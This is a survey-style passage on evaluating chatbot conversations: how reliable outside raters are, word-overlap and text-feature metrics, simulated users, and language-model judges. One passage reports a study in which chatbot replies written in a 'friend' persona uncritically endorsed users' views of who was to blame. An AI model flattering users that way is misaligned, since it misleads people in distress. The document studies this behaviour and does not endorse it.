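The table shows the reliability of one reader and of the average of about five for some of the qualities.

| Quality | One reader | Average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 |
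| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Understanding of the user | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Response quality | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Ratings of humanness, the quality closest to naturalness, were the least reliable of the 18. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about 16 readers to rate humanness as reliably as five readers rate accuracy. Even the highest single-reader reliability, 0.30, means that most of the variation in one reader's scores did not come from differences between the conversations.

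A simpler statistical model gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute this to some readers being stricter than others. That explanation is doubtful, because the table's figures also count differences in strictness as error, and the two models should give nearly the same answer when conversations are assigned at random. Alpha, a third method, gave 0.14 to 0.28, close to the single-reader figures. The zeros may reflect a problem in fitting the simpler model.

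The readers' scores for different qualities were also correlated. Thirteen of the 18 fell into three tight groups. One consisted of satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy, another of user control, adaptability and attentiveness, and the third included accuracy, usefulness, understanding and response quality. The three groups were closely related to each other. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the answers to separate questions. Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and adequacy of interaction fell outside the groups, though this may be partly due to noise, since unreliable scores correlate weakly with everything.

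Part of the pattern could arise without a halo, because a recommender that understands what people want will usually make more accurate suggestions, and people will be more satisfied with them. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could change one quality and keep the others the same, for example by replacing a good film suggestion with a bad one without changing the tone. If ratings of attentiveness also fell, that would be better evidence of a halo.

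If all the readers let their overall impression influence their ratings of specific qualities, adding more readers would not remove this halo effect. Müller and colleagues recommend asking several people about a small number of qualities. Their study does not show whether five readers' ratings would match how the people originally looking for films felt, because it did not collect ratings from those people.

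### Predicting one person's answers

*AttuneBench*, the test of emotional intelligence mentioned earlier, does include the users' own answers. Eleven people held 200 conversations with language models about topics such as money, family and hobbies. At each turn they could record how they felt. Afterwards they marked whether they would have wanted certain things in the reply, such as a follow-up question, and chose between alternative replies. Three annotators later read seven of the conversations and tried to predict these answers.

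The three annotators correctly predicted 74%, 80% and 81% of the yes/no answers about what the participant wanted. The figures for agreement between them imply that chance alone would have produced 50% to 60%. On choices between two replies, they were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, so one did no better than chance. They also rated how well the chatbot had met the participant's needs, on a four-point scale, and matched the participant's rating in two, four and five of the seven conversations.

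One annotator had been the user in one of the seven conversations and rated it again weeks later. They repeated 80% of their yes/no answers and 60% of their choices between replies. Their rating of how clear their emotions had been stayed the same, but their rating of how well the chatbot had met their needs changed. When rating other people's conversations, they had correctly predicted 73% of the users' yes/no answers and 64% of their choices. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that some of the gap between users and readers comes from users' own inconsistency. If other users also repeat only about 80% of their yes/no answers, it makes little sense to expect an outside reader to match 95% of them.

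### What a transcript leaves out

Readers may not know what the user was trying to do. Suppose the traveller in the Oslo dialogue has a meeting at six and hasn't mentioned it. "The next flight to Oslo leaves at four" looks helpful to a reader, but the traveller knows it means missing the meeting.

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) found that how closely outside annotators' ratings matched users' satisfaction depended heavily on what the annotators rated, even for simple requests to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. When they rated each response separately, the average of their ratings correlated at 0.76 with users' satisfaction. When they rated the interaction so far, the correlation was 0.32. That task required them to decide where the user had moved on to a new goal, and they barely agreed on this (kappa of 0.16).

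*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of programs that operate a computer for someone, more clearly isolates the effect of knowing the user's aim. A language model played the user and knew the full need, while two people rated the results without seeing the original task. The people agreed more with another outside judge, a program, than with the simulated user. But the simulated user's ratings better distinguished successful results from failures. Outside raters can therefore agree with one another partly because they all lack the same information.

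The evidence from *AttuneBench* is less clear. Its participants chose up to two goals from a short list, such as venting or help with a decision. The annotators' choices overlapped with theirs by only 0.07 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as random guesses would. Yet GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 over all 200 conversations, which suggests that the transcripts often contained enough information to infer the goal. The annotators may have missed it or selected too few options.

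Mood is harder to judge. The same annotators guessed which of 20 emotions participants had recorded at each turn, and scored between 0.17 and 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. The scoring was strict, since "nervous" did not count as "jittery", but the result gives little reason to trust a reader's judgment of how a user felt.

A user's prior knowledge affects what counts as a good answer. An explanation that an outside reader finds informative may bore a pianist who asked about the history of the piano. None of these studies measured prior knowledge separately, so its importance is unclear.

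Users also have different standards. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used an existing collection of conversations in which 90 people had rated their satisfaction with 6,474 chatbot replies about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. When general-purpose language models judged the replies without knowing the user's history, their scores correlated with these ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. With a profile of the user and a summary of their past ratings, the correlation rose to 0.36, but a method that simply reused the person's earlier ratings reached 0.33. The judges may therefore have done poorly largely because they did not know how generous or demanding each person was.

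Personality may be less useful. In *AttuneBench*, most language models did no better overall when given each participant's psychological profile and pre-conversation mood, though this test covered only 25 conversations.

### The case for outside ratings

User ratings are also seriously limited because few users give them. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. Users repeated a request 10,337 times, so a lack of dislikes is poor evidence that people were satisfied.

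The few who respond may also be unusual. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer service contacts at a consumer goods company. Customers had rated only 6% of them. Rated contacts averaged 3.62 out of 5 for satisfaction, while a language model's estimates for all contacts averaged 2.91, which suggests that dissatisfied customers were less likely to respond. The model's scores correlated at about 0.65 with the ratings customers gave, but no one can check its scores for customers who gave none. Hong and Potteiger work for a company whose software produced the estimates.

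Outside readers are cheap enough to rate many more conversations. Müller and colleagues paid £3.75 for a batch of ten, or about 44p for each usable set of 18 ratings. The same readers can also judge several chatbots by the same standards, while each user may have tried only one. Outside readers also have less reason than users to favour a chatbot for being agreeable, since it wasn't agreeing with them.

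This independence matters most when a pleasant reply could do harm. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to people's posts about their problems, either in its default style or as a friend or therapist. Replies written as a friend were more likely to endorse the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame. Ninety-four members of the public rated a sample of the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). When asked to look for endorsement, they detected only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked.

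These members of the public were also readers, so the result shows that training helps, not that users and readers differ. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa of 0.40). But someone in distress who has just heard that they are right seems unlikely to notice endorsement any better.

Whether researchers can rely on an outside rating therefore depends on what they want to know. Trained readers can look for contradictions, false statements or uncritical endorsements, and may find some that the user missed. In the ABC-Eval study, readers' labels for specific behaviours were generally better than their broader ratings at predicting users' opinions. But to find out whether a chatbot sounded like the user, or gave them what they wanted, researchers should ask the user.

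## Whether computed text features follow human ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have long looked for a computed measure that could replace them. The evidence is discouraging for single conversations. It is more encouraging for comparisons between whole chatbots, though those comparisons often include very few chatbots.

### Overlap with a reference reply

The best-known early test, *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), found that reference-based metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE had little or no correlation with human ratings of chatbot replies. According to Zhang and Traum, the scores could not distinguish good replies from random ones, and two further studies in 2017 reported similarly weak correlations. Researchers kept using the scores, partly because they are convenient. In 2023, LAPDOG's designers reported F1,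 BLEU and ROUGE-L for the chatbot with an invented personality and borrowed stories, which they had also trained using these scores.

Zhang and Traum give two examples of misleading word-overlap scores. In the first, the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", and the chatbot's reply differs only in starting with "No". Eight of the nine words match, so F1 and ROUGE-L are both 89 out of 100, and BLEU is also 89. Yet the reply contradicts the reference and hardly makes sense. In the second, the reference is "I enjoy visiting Disney World annually", and the reply is "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip". Most people would say this means much the same, but it shares no words with the reference. F1 and ROUGE-L are 0, and BLEU is 3.

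These example sentences show only that such errors are possible. To see how the scores relate to ratings in practice, Zhang and Traum restored the turns that LAPDOG's code had dropped, then retrained LAPDOG and a simpler chatbot that used no stories. For each of 20 test dialogues, four judges saw a reply from each chatbot and the original human reply, without knowing which was which. The judges were Traum, a master's student and two language models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They rated each reply's overall quality from 1 to 5 and ranked the three replies.

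The table shows the Pearson correlations between the judges' ratings and the scores, averaged over the two chatbots. It leaves out the human replies because they were the references.

| Judge | BLEU | ROUGE-L | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Second person | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| o1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

All twelve figures are low. With only 20 dialogues, each is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so a modest relation is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Noise in the ratings can't explain the low figures. The two people's ratings correlated at 0.44 on average, and if that is the reliability of one person's ratings, a perfect measure could still have reached √0.44 ≈ 0.66.

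Some of the individual results behind the averages also contradict each other. The second person's ratings correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.40 for LAPDOG's replies but at −0.13 for the simpler chatbot's. The first person tended to rank the simpler chatbot's replies worse when they overlapped more with the reference. Such differences are unsurprising with 20 replies per chatbot and so many correlations.

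LAPDOG scored slightly higher than the simpler chatbot on F1 (18.1 to 17.2) but lower on ROUGE-L (19.3 to 19.8) and BLEU (6.6 to 8.0). The two human judges gave the simpler chatbot a higher average rating, 2.83 to 2.45, but the combined ratings of all four judges showed no significant difference. Both chatbots were rated well below the human replies, which averaged 3.85. Someone who saw only the F1 scores might have concluded that the stories helped.

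The judges rated only overall quality. The study therefore leaves open whether overlap is more closely related to fluency, say, than to coherence.

### Averages for whole chatbots

Measures of a conversation's own text need no reference, so researchers can compute them for live chats. An early test came from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which sixteen university teams built "socialbots" for casual conversation with users of Amazon's voice assistant. *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, by Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, describes the 2017 results. Users held millions of spoken conversations and gave hundreds of thousands of ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, for how they felt about speaking with the same socialbot again.

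The team computed several measures for each socialbot and correlated them with its user ratings.

| Measure for each socialbot | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|
| Share of responses that annotators marked as incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate | −0.88 |
| Median duration of conversations | 0.81 |
| Average number of consecutive turns on one subject | 0.73 |
| Average frequency of topics | 0.37 (not significant) |
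| Coverage of different subjects | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Number of different topical keywords | 0.07 (not significant) |

The strongest correlation doesn't support automatic analysis, because people marked the faulty responses, but it does suggest that users cared about coherence. Duration and the number of turns on one subject can be measured without annotators. However, both may result from a good conversation, since someone who is enjoying a chat about basketball will continue it. Long conversations can also result from repeated misunderstandings, though Venkatesh and colleagues checked a random sample and considered this effect negligible.

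The topic classifier sorted each turn into one of 26 subjects, such as sports or politics, and was right about 82% of the time. The number of different topical keywords, such as "Obama" or "NBA", was the measure closest to vocabulary range, and it had practically no relation to ratings.

Venkatesh and colleagues do not state how many data points they used to calculate these correlations. They treat a correlation of 0.40 as significant and one of 0.37 as not, which suggests between 20 and 30 data points. With so few, the true correlation for the reported 0.73 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

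They also combined ten measures into a single score, giving a socialbot one point for each measure on which it matched the best socialbots. This score correlated with user ratings at 0.66, lower than duration alone, even though the example they give includes the average user rating among the ten measures. The correlation may be lower because scoring each measure as pass or fail discards a lot of information, and because weak measures counted as much as strong ones.

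### From six chatbots to one conversation

The same team also tried to predict ratings of single conversations. They trained a program on about 60,000 of them, using the words in each turn, the overlap between the user's words and the socialbot's, the duration, the number of turns and the response time. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.35, accounting for 12% of the variation. The program did much worse than duration had done across socialbots, even though it used far more information than any one measure in the table.

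A similar problem affects a result from self-play, in which a chatbot talks to itself. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used self-play to evaluate six open-domain chatbots, scoring the conversations with a combination of automatic measures of sentiment, meaning and engagement. *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems* (Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) reports that these scores correlated above 0.7 with ratings from people who had chatted with the same chatbots. People rated quality, fluency, diversity, empathy and contingency, which is roughly how well replies follow from what the user has written.

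Six chatbots are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the correlation across them is 0.7, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to almost 1. A combination of several measures can also be tuned to fit six averages, so it needs to be tested on chatbots that were not used in the tuning.

A measure could correlate perfectly with chatbots' average ratings and still predict the ratings of single conversations poorly, because averaging removes most of the differences between conversations. In the Alexa Prize, ratings had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 1.5 stars. If the socialbots' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, a measure that assigned every conversation its socialbot's exact average would correlate with single ratings at only 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2.

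The gap is wider with self-play. The program scored conversations that each chatbot had with itself, while people rated their own conversations with it, so no conversation had both a score and a user rating. Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), however, had people rate the self-play conversations. In a test of five chatbots, those ratings correlated at 0.57 with scores from Deriu and Cieliebak's measure, AutoJudge, according to Sanders and colleagues.

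Sanders and colleagues also checked a self-play result with users. Their chatbot asked people to donate to a charity, and one version planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply. In self-play, this version produced more positive language and more apparent willingness to donate than a version without planning. Thirty students then each chatted with one of the two versions. Those who had the planning version found it friendlier and more confident, in line with the self-play result, but were less willing to use it again. The two groups' answers to the two questions about donating did not differ significantly.

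The planning version took 5 to 10 seconds to reply, which may have put people off, and an analysis of the text alone would miss this delay. Some students also complained about repetition, vague answers or pressure to donate, though these complaints came from users of both versions. Each group had only 14 people after exclusions, and with 19 questions, one of the four differences could easily be due to chance. Still, users' opinions did not all move in the same direction, so a measure of positive language could at best predict some of them.

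### Perplexity

Perplexity once looked like a promising substitute for ratings. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, tested different versions of Google's chatbot Meena. People labelled whether each reply was sensible and whether it was specific. Across the versions, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in the average of the two labels.

Perplexity here measured how well each version of Meena predicted text that people had written, not Meena's own conversations. Each version therefore had a single figure, which may help developers choose between versions but cannot distinguish a good conversation from a bad one with the same chatbot.

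Perplexity also does not account for how a chatbot turns its predictions into replies. In *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) pointed out that two chatbots with the same perplexity can perform very differently if they select their words by different methods. For example, in the comparison by Smith and colleagues described earlier, BlenderBot3B and the version of it with shorter replies make the same predictions, so they have the same perplexity on human text. Yet raters usually judged the one with longer replies more human. The link found for Meena may therefore hold among versions that produce their replies in the same way, but it does not extend to chatbots in general.

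### Word categories

*Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) used LIWC to compare conversations that users liked with ones they disliked. Its chatbot, Gradschool.chat, helped students and junior researchers think about their research plans. It asked about their interests and answered questions about a professor they might want to work with. After every three messages, users had to give a thumbs up or thumbs down. During one week in November 2023, 173 people held 223 conversations. The analysis covered 179 ratings, 116 of them positive.

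In conversations with negative ratings, users wrote "I" and similar words 0.55 times as often as in those with positive ratings, and the chatbot used "you" words 0.63 times as often. Users wrote achievement words 2.13 times as often in the negatively rated conversations.

Park and colleagues also read the messages that contained achievement words. In the conversations with negative ratings, 78% of these messages were questions about the professor, such as "What is his latest work?" In those with positive ratings, 83% of the achievement words were about the user's own work. This difference seems to have mattered, but LIWC counts both uses in the same category. The percentage alone therefore could not show it, and might suggest that users dislike talking about achievement.

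The results may also reflect why people used the chatbot. In 150 of the 223 conversations, users shared nothing about themselves. These users asked three questions on average before leaving, while those who discussed their own work sent about six messages. Someone who wanted a quick fact about a professor had little reason to write "I", and may have been annoyed when the chatbot kept asking about their interests. One user complained about this. Park and colleagues did not vary the chatbot's wording in this study, so the ratings don't show whether more "you" words would have made users happier.

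Some of the differences are probably due to chance too. Eight categories differed significantly in users' messages and 20 in the chatbot's, but LIWC has dozens of categories, and Park and colleagues do not mention adjusting for the number of tests. Other differences seem to result from the topic of conversation. For example, the chatbot used words for men 1.55 times as often when the rating was negative, presumably because those conversations were more often about a male professor.

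The same paper includes a laboratory study in which word counts differed between groups but participants' self-ratings did not differ significantly. Participants considered whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. One group wrote down their thoughts alone, and the others talked to a chatbot that asked questions, gave advice, or did both. People whose chatbot did both used more leisure words than any other group, and outside raters counted more reasons in what they wrote. The self-ratings covered participants' own thinking, such as how deeply they had considered the choice. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in these ratings. Still, an evaluator with only the LIWC results could not have known whether participants felt the conversation had helped.

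### Readability, length and vocabulary

In the largest recent study of these features, Wang and colleagues looked at what users did next instead of asking for ratings. They analysed more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about finance or health, from July to October 2025. They recorded whether users repeated a request, and whether they asked for clarification because they had not understood a reply. They measured only the text before the first repetition or clarification request, so that the user's reaction could not affect the measures. In conversations with neither, they used the whole text.

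Readability was not significantly related to repeated requests in either field, but users asked for clarification slightly more often after text that the Flesch formula scored as easier. Taken at face value, the reported figures mean that the odds of a clarification request were about a fifth higher when the reading ease score was 20 points higher. If the formula measured how well people understood the replies, higher scores should have been followed by fewer such requests.

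Each additional 100 words per reply was associated with about 26% lower odds of a repeated request. More varied vocabulary, measured by MTLD, was also associated with fewer repeated requests. Lists, headings and bold text were more common before repeated requests in both fields, but in health conversations they were less common before requests for clarification.

These relations also depended on other text features. Varied vocabulary went with fewer repetitions mainly when replies were short. The difference shrank as replies grew longer, and in finance it reversed at about 600 words. Also in finance, longer replies went with fewer requests for clarification if the text was hard to read, but more if it was easy. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the points where these relations reverse as general thresholds. If the pattern is real, though, no single correlation between vocabulary and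 quality would hold for all replies.

The study cannot show that the wording caused users' reactions. Chatbots write longer answers to some questions than to others, and broad labels for the topic and the user's aim capture only part of this variation. The statistical models also do not appear to adjust for the number of turns. A conversation with only one user message cannot contain a repeated request, so if these conversations tended to have longer replies, that alone would make long replies look helpful.

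Repetition was also strongly related to the user's task and choice of chatbot. In finance, the odds of a repeated request were 2.1 times as high when the conversation involved complex research, and about 19% lower when it involved looking up a simple fact. The odds were about four times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT, even after adjustment for the measured text features. Users chose their own chatbot and only about 3,000 of the conversations were with Gemini, so this is not a fair comparison of the two. But the result suggests that factors other than readability, length, vocabulary and formatting led to much of the repetition.

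Repetition is also an imperfect sign of dissatisfaction, since some users repeat a request only to make it more specific, and a dissatisfied user may leave instead of repeating it.

### Differences from human conversation

Other researchers compare a chatbot's text with human text, without using ratings, and treat similarity as a sign of quality. This makes some sense for naturalness, which is defined by what people would say. But a difference between the two sets of texts does not show whether anyone would notice it or which text they would prefer.

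The many LIWC differences that Sandler and colleagues found between ChatGPT-3.5 and people are an example, because the team collected no ratings of either. The study had so many dialogues that even small differences were statistically significant. ChatGPT averaged 20.2 for analytical thinking and people averaged 17.0, but scores varied so much between dialogues that the two groups overlapped almost entirely. Both used positive emotion words at nearly the same rate, 2.40% for ChatGPT and 2.36% for people.

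Sandler and colleagues interpret many of the differences between ChatGPT and people as differences in skill. They treat ChatGPT's higher "clout" score as evidence that it pays more attention to the other speaker. They describe authenticity as the only category in which people did better, with an average of 64 to ChatGPT's 52. But if naturalness means resembling a person, a clout score far above the human average counts against ChatGPT. We would need human ratings to tell which interpretation fits users' experience.

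Human conversation is not always a good model. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) took 300 extracts from real meetings and debates and had language models write their own versions of the next 30 turns. Another language model rated the real and simulated versions from 1 to 10. The real ones averaged 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. Simulations by models told only to write human-like conversation averaged between 8.2 and 9.9. The people interrupted each other, wandered off topic and avoided questions, which the models rarely did.

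This orderliness is a fault in a simulated meeting, but it is presumably an advantage in a chatbot that helps someone rebook a flight. Meetings with several speakers differ a great deal from a chat with an airline, but the general problem remains that a more human conversation isn't necessarily a better one.

Similar average ratings can also be misleading. Kamoi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on human conversations and had it write one turn at a time. Its average ratings were 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness, almost the same as people's. But it repeated itself far more than people did, according to a count of specific behaviours. In one extract, the speakers do little except agree with each other.

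The choice of measure also affects which text seems most human. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 conversations between real users and chatbots with seven simulations in which a language model played the user. The table shows the user's side for three of these simulations. UserLM is a model trained on real users' messages, some from the same collection as the 1,000 real conversations. GPT-5.2 was told to act either as "a human user" or as a particular person suited to the task.

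| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Flesch-Kincaid grade | MTLD | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 11.4 | 59 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 10.1 | 21 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.2, "a human user" | 5.0 | 659 | 9.3 | 153 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, particular person | 7.0 | 2,102 | 12.1 | 130 | 6.5 |

UserLM is closest to real users in words per conversation and in vocabulary, though its vocabulary is still much less varied. GPT-5.2 playing "a human user" is closest in error rate. When playing a particular person, GPT-5.2 is closest in readability and matches real users' average number of turns, but it writes 14 times as many words. An evaluator who chose only one or two of these measures could make any of the three simulated users seem the most realistic.

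Simulated users also tended to give much more positive feedback and to disclose more about themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that such users are easier to talk to, and that tests which rely on them may make chatbots look better than they are. That is plausible, but they compared the users' behaviour and did not measure how well the chatbot did with each group. A researcher could test this by having outside readers rate the chatbot's replies in both sets of conversations. Higher ratings for the replies in the simulated conversations would support the warning.

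## Whether language models used as judges follow human ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores conversations against written criteria. It is almost as convenient as a word count but can also respond to meaning, so it might detect contradictions that word counts miss. Published correlations between LLM judges' scores and human ratings range from about zero to 0.99. Much of that range seems to come from differences between the tests rather than between the judges.

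### From criteria to score

The evaluator writes a prompt that names the quality to be rated, describes the points on the scale and includes the conversation. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example for naturalness. A score of 1 means that the reply is unnatural, 2 that it is strange but not entirely unnatural, and 3 that it is natural. The prompt then tells the model to read the conversation and the reply, and to score the reply by these criteria. The criteria don't define "natural", so the score depends on how the model interprets the word.

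Language models usually pick each word partly at random, according to its probability, so the same prompt may produce a 4 one time and a 5 the next. G-Eval, an influential method from 2023, makes use of this. As Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) explain in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, the model first writes its own evaluation steps from the criteria. It then scores the conversation many times (20 in their tests), and the final score is the average. Suppose a judge gives the Oslo dialogue a 3 for naturalness three times, a 4 twelve times and a 5 five times:

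(3 × 3 + 12 × 4 + 5 × 5) / 20 = 4.1

The average can separate conversations that would all have received a 4 from a single answer. If the evaluator has access to the model's probabilities, one pass is enough:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

An LLM judge is automated, but it isn't a linguistic measure, because no fixed rule connects the text to the score. The evaluator specifies the question but not how to work out the answer, so a reader can't check the judge's 4.1 by hand the way they can check that the chatbot in the Oslo dialogue used 29 different words. Perplexity also comes from a language model, but by a defined calculation.

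A judge's score can also change with the prompt's wording, with the model version and from one run to the next. When Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4.1 evaluate the same conversations five times for MEDAL, its overall scores on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. An LLM judge is better treated as an automated outside reader, whose scores need the same checks as a human reader's.

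### A hundred dialogues without a fluency fault

Mendonça and colleagues argued in 2024 that early tests of LLM judges, which had given encouraging results, were too easy. Most of the conversations in those tests came from old chatbots, whose irrelevant or garbled replies almost any reader could spot. Mendonça's team instead used 100 English dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written, with an average of four turns. Three experts from the team's laboratory marked whether each dialogue was fluent, coherent and consistent with common sense, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

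The experts found no fluency faults in the dialogues. The language models used as judges rated 97 to 100 of the dialogues as fluent, but this doesn't show that they can detect faults, because a program that called every dialogue fluent would have agreed with the experts every time.

A majority of the three experts marked 12 dialogues as incoherent, so coherence was a real test for the judges. Each expert's labels correlated at about 0.70 with the average of all three, a figure slightly inflated by including the expert's own label in the average. Mendonça and colleagues tried eight combinations of model and prompt as judges, and their correlations with the experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.27. In one dialogue, a speaker who plans to move back to their home country reassures their partner that they won't be in different countries. The human rating for overall quality was 2, while GPT-4 labelled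 the dialogue coherent and gave it a 5.

The correlations are also misleading about which judge was more useful. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 marked one dialogue as incoherent and was right, while GPT-4 marked six and was right about two. GPT-4's four false alarms lowered its correlation to 0.17, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5, but an evaluator who planned to check the marked dialogues by hand would have preferred GPT-4 because it found two incoherent dialogues instead of one.

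Some of the disagreement arose because the model judges applied knowledge that the experts had not. In one dialogue, someone wants to patent a catalytic converter they have invented. A model judge marked this as a common-sense error because catalytic converters already exist, but the experts had counted only everyday knowledge as common sense.

Although the judges it tested are long outdated, the study changed how researchers should read earlier results. It showed that how closely a judge appears to match human ratings depends heavily on the conversations it rates. LLM-Eval, a prompting method, had reached a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of overall quality on older conversations, but it reached only 0.38 on the new dialogues, even with GPT-4.

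### Predicting what users would answer

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the following year's Dialog System Technology Challenge, a competition for researchers that compared automatic scores with the opinions of people who had held the conversations. Undergraduates held 120 conversations of about 15 turns with six chatbots, on topics such as finding an apartment, and then filled in a survey. Competitors had to predict the students' answers on ten qualities, which included relevance, empathy, trustworthiness and overall quality but not coherence, naturalness or fluency. To encourage efficient methods, the organisers allowed only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which ruled out the strongest judge models of the time.

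The organisers' own baseline, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a simple prompt, did best. Its Spearman correlations with users' answers averaged 0.168, compared with 0.150 and 0.136 for the two competing teams. These figures are generous because the organisers ignored minus signs when averaging, in case a competitor had reversed a scale. The baseline's correlations for trust, skill and proactivity were slightly negative, and counting them as negative lowers its average to 0.12. With 120 conversations, random scores should average about 0.07 by the organisers' method.

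The baseline did best on repetition (0.39) and overall quality (0.38), and reached only 0.06 for empathy. Small models are one likely reason for the low figures, but the judge also had to predict particular users' reactions from a transcript. The judges that Wang, Guo and colleagues tested had similar trouble without a user's history. The questions also differed. Users were asked whether the chatbot seemed skilled, while the judge was asked whether it gave accurate and relevant information, and the judge's prompt defined "talent" in almost the same words.

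All the automatic methods also favoured Mistral, one of the six chatbots, but the students ranked it significantly lower. The organisers think this probably explains why correlations were much lower in the final test than on the development data. Averaging over more conversations would not correct this kind of error, because every conversation with Mistral would push the average in the same direction.

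### Stronger results in 2026

In two tests from June 2026, judges from Google's Gemma 4 family agreed more closely with people. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) evaluated programs that fix software while discussing the problem with a simulated user. People and the judge rated 360 dialogues from 12 of these programs on three-point scales. Their agreement was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, measured by a weighted kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

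The judge was better at ranking the programs. Human ratings for naturalness differed significantly for 42 of the 66 pairs of programs, and the judge put all 42 in the same order as people did. For coherence, it agreed with people on 43 of 51 pairs, or 84.3%. These results leave out the pairs whose human ratings did not differ significantly, which would have been the hardest to rank.

Some of the faults were also easy to notice. Programs based on the model Devstral never replied to the user in 23% to 34% of dialogues, and those based on GPT-5 often repeated parts of their hidden instructions. King and Flanigan defined naturalness as how easy the program was to understand and talk to, which is broader than sounding like a person. Their definition of coherence included whether the program's turns led towards solving the task, so a judge had to assess the plan of the whole conversation.

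In *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers asked an assistant to arrange things such as flights and restaurant tables. Six people and a language model judge rated 60 of the conversations from 1 to 5. The Spearman correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.457 for coherence and 0.525 for helpfulness. Disagreement among the people was too small to explain the coherence result. Their agreement on coherence, measured by alpha, was 0.687, so a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about √0.687 = 0.83 even with a single person's ratings.

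One likely reason is that the judge gave nearly everything full marks. Across the whole test, 11 of the 12 assistants averaged between 4.74 and 4.99 for coherence.

UPHELD, the collection introduced in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, gave less favourable results. Professional scriptwriters wrote its dialogues, and five people compared each model-written turn with the writer's next turn. Four versions of an LLM judge correlated at 0.23 to 0.40 with human ratings of content similarity, and at 0.15 to 0.35 with ratings of style similarity. The cosine similarity of embeddings, a much simpler method, correlated at 0.58 and 0.41 respectively.

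This comparison was probably unfair to the judges, because the paper describes them as working without a reference, whereas the people and the embedding method compared the two turns directly. However, judges given the human raters' instructions did even worse. Combining several automatic scores helped. One statistical model that combined them reached 0.63 for content, but only 0.23 and 0.32 on two other collections. A simpler combination reached 0.59, and 0.50 and 0.58 on the other two.

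The model judges agreed with people much more on items where people agreed with each other. The table shows how closely the judges matched the most common human answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agreement among the five people | Judge with a 1–5 scale | Judge with a yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the same answer | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four gave the same answer | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five gave the same answer | 0.63 | 0.93 |

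One explanation is that the most common answer is a poor standard when people are divided. Another is that people agree on items with obvious answers, which are also easy for the judge. For example, human agreement was highest for random replies and rephrased versions of the writer's own turn, both of which the team had added as checks.

### Tests of more recent judges

The most recent judges in these studies agreed well with human experts on spoken conversations. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with five experts on 140 speakers' parts in 100 conversations. Opus 5 matched the experts' majority view in 89.3% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 85.0%, while the experts agreed with one another in 77% to 88%. The comparison slightly favours the judges, because a majority of five is steadier than one person's view. The judges also read the text the speech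 models produced, while the experts listened to the audio.

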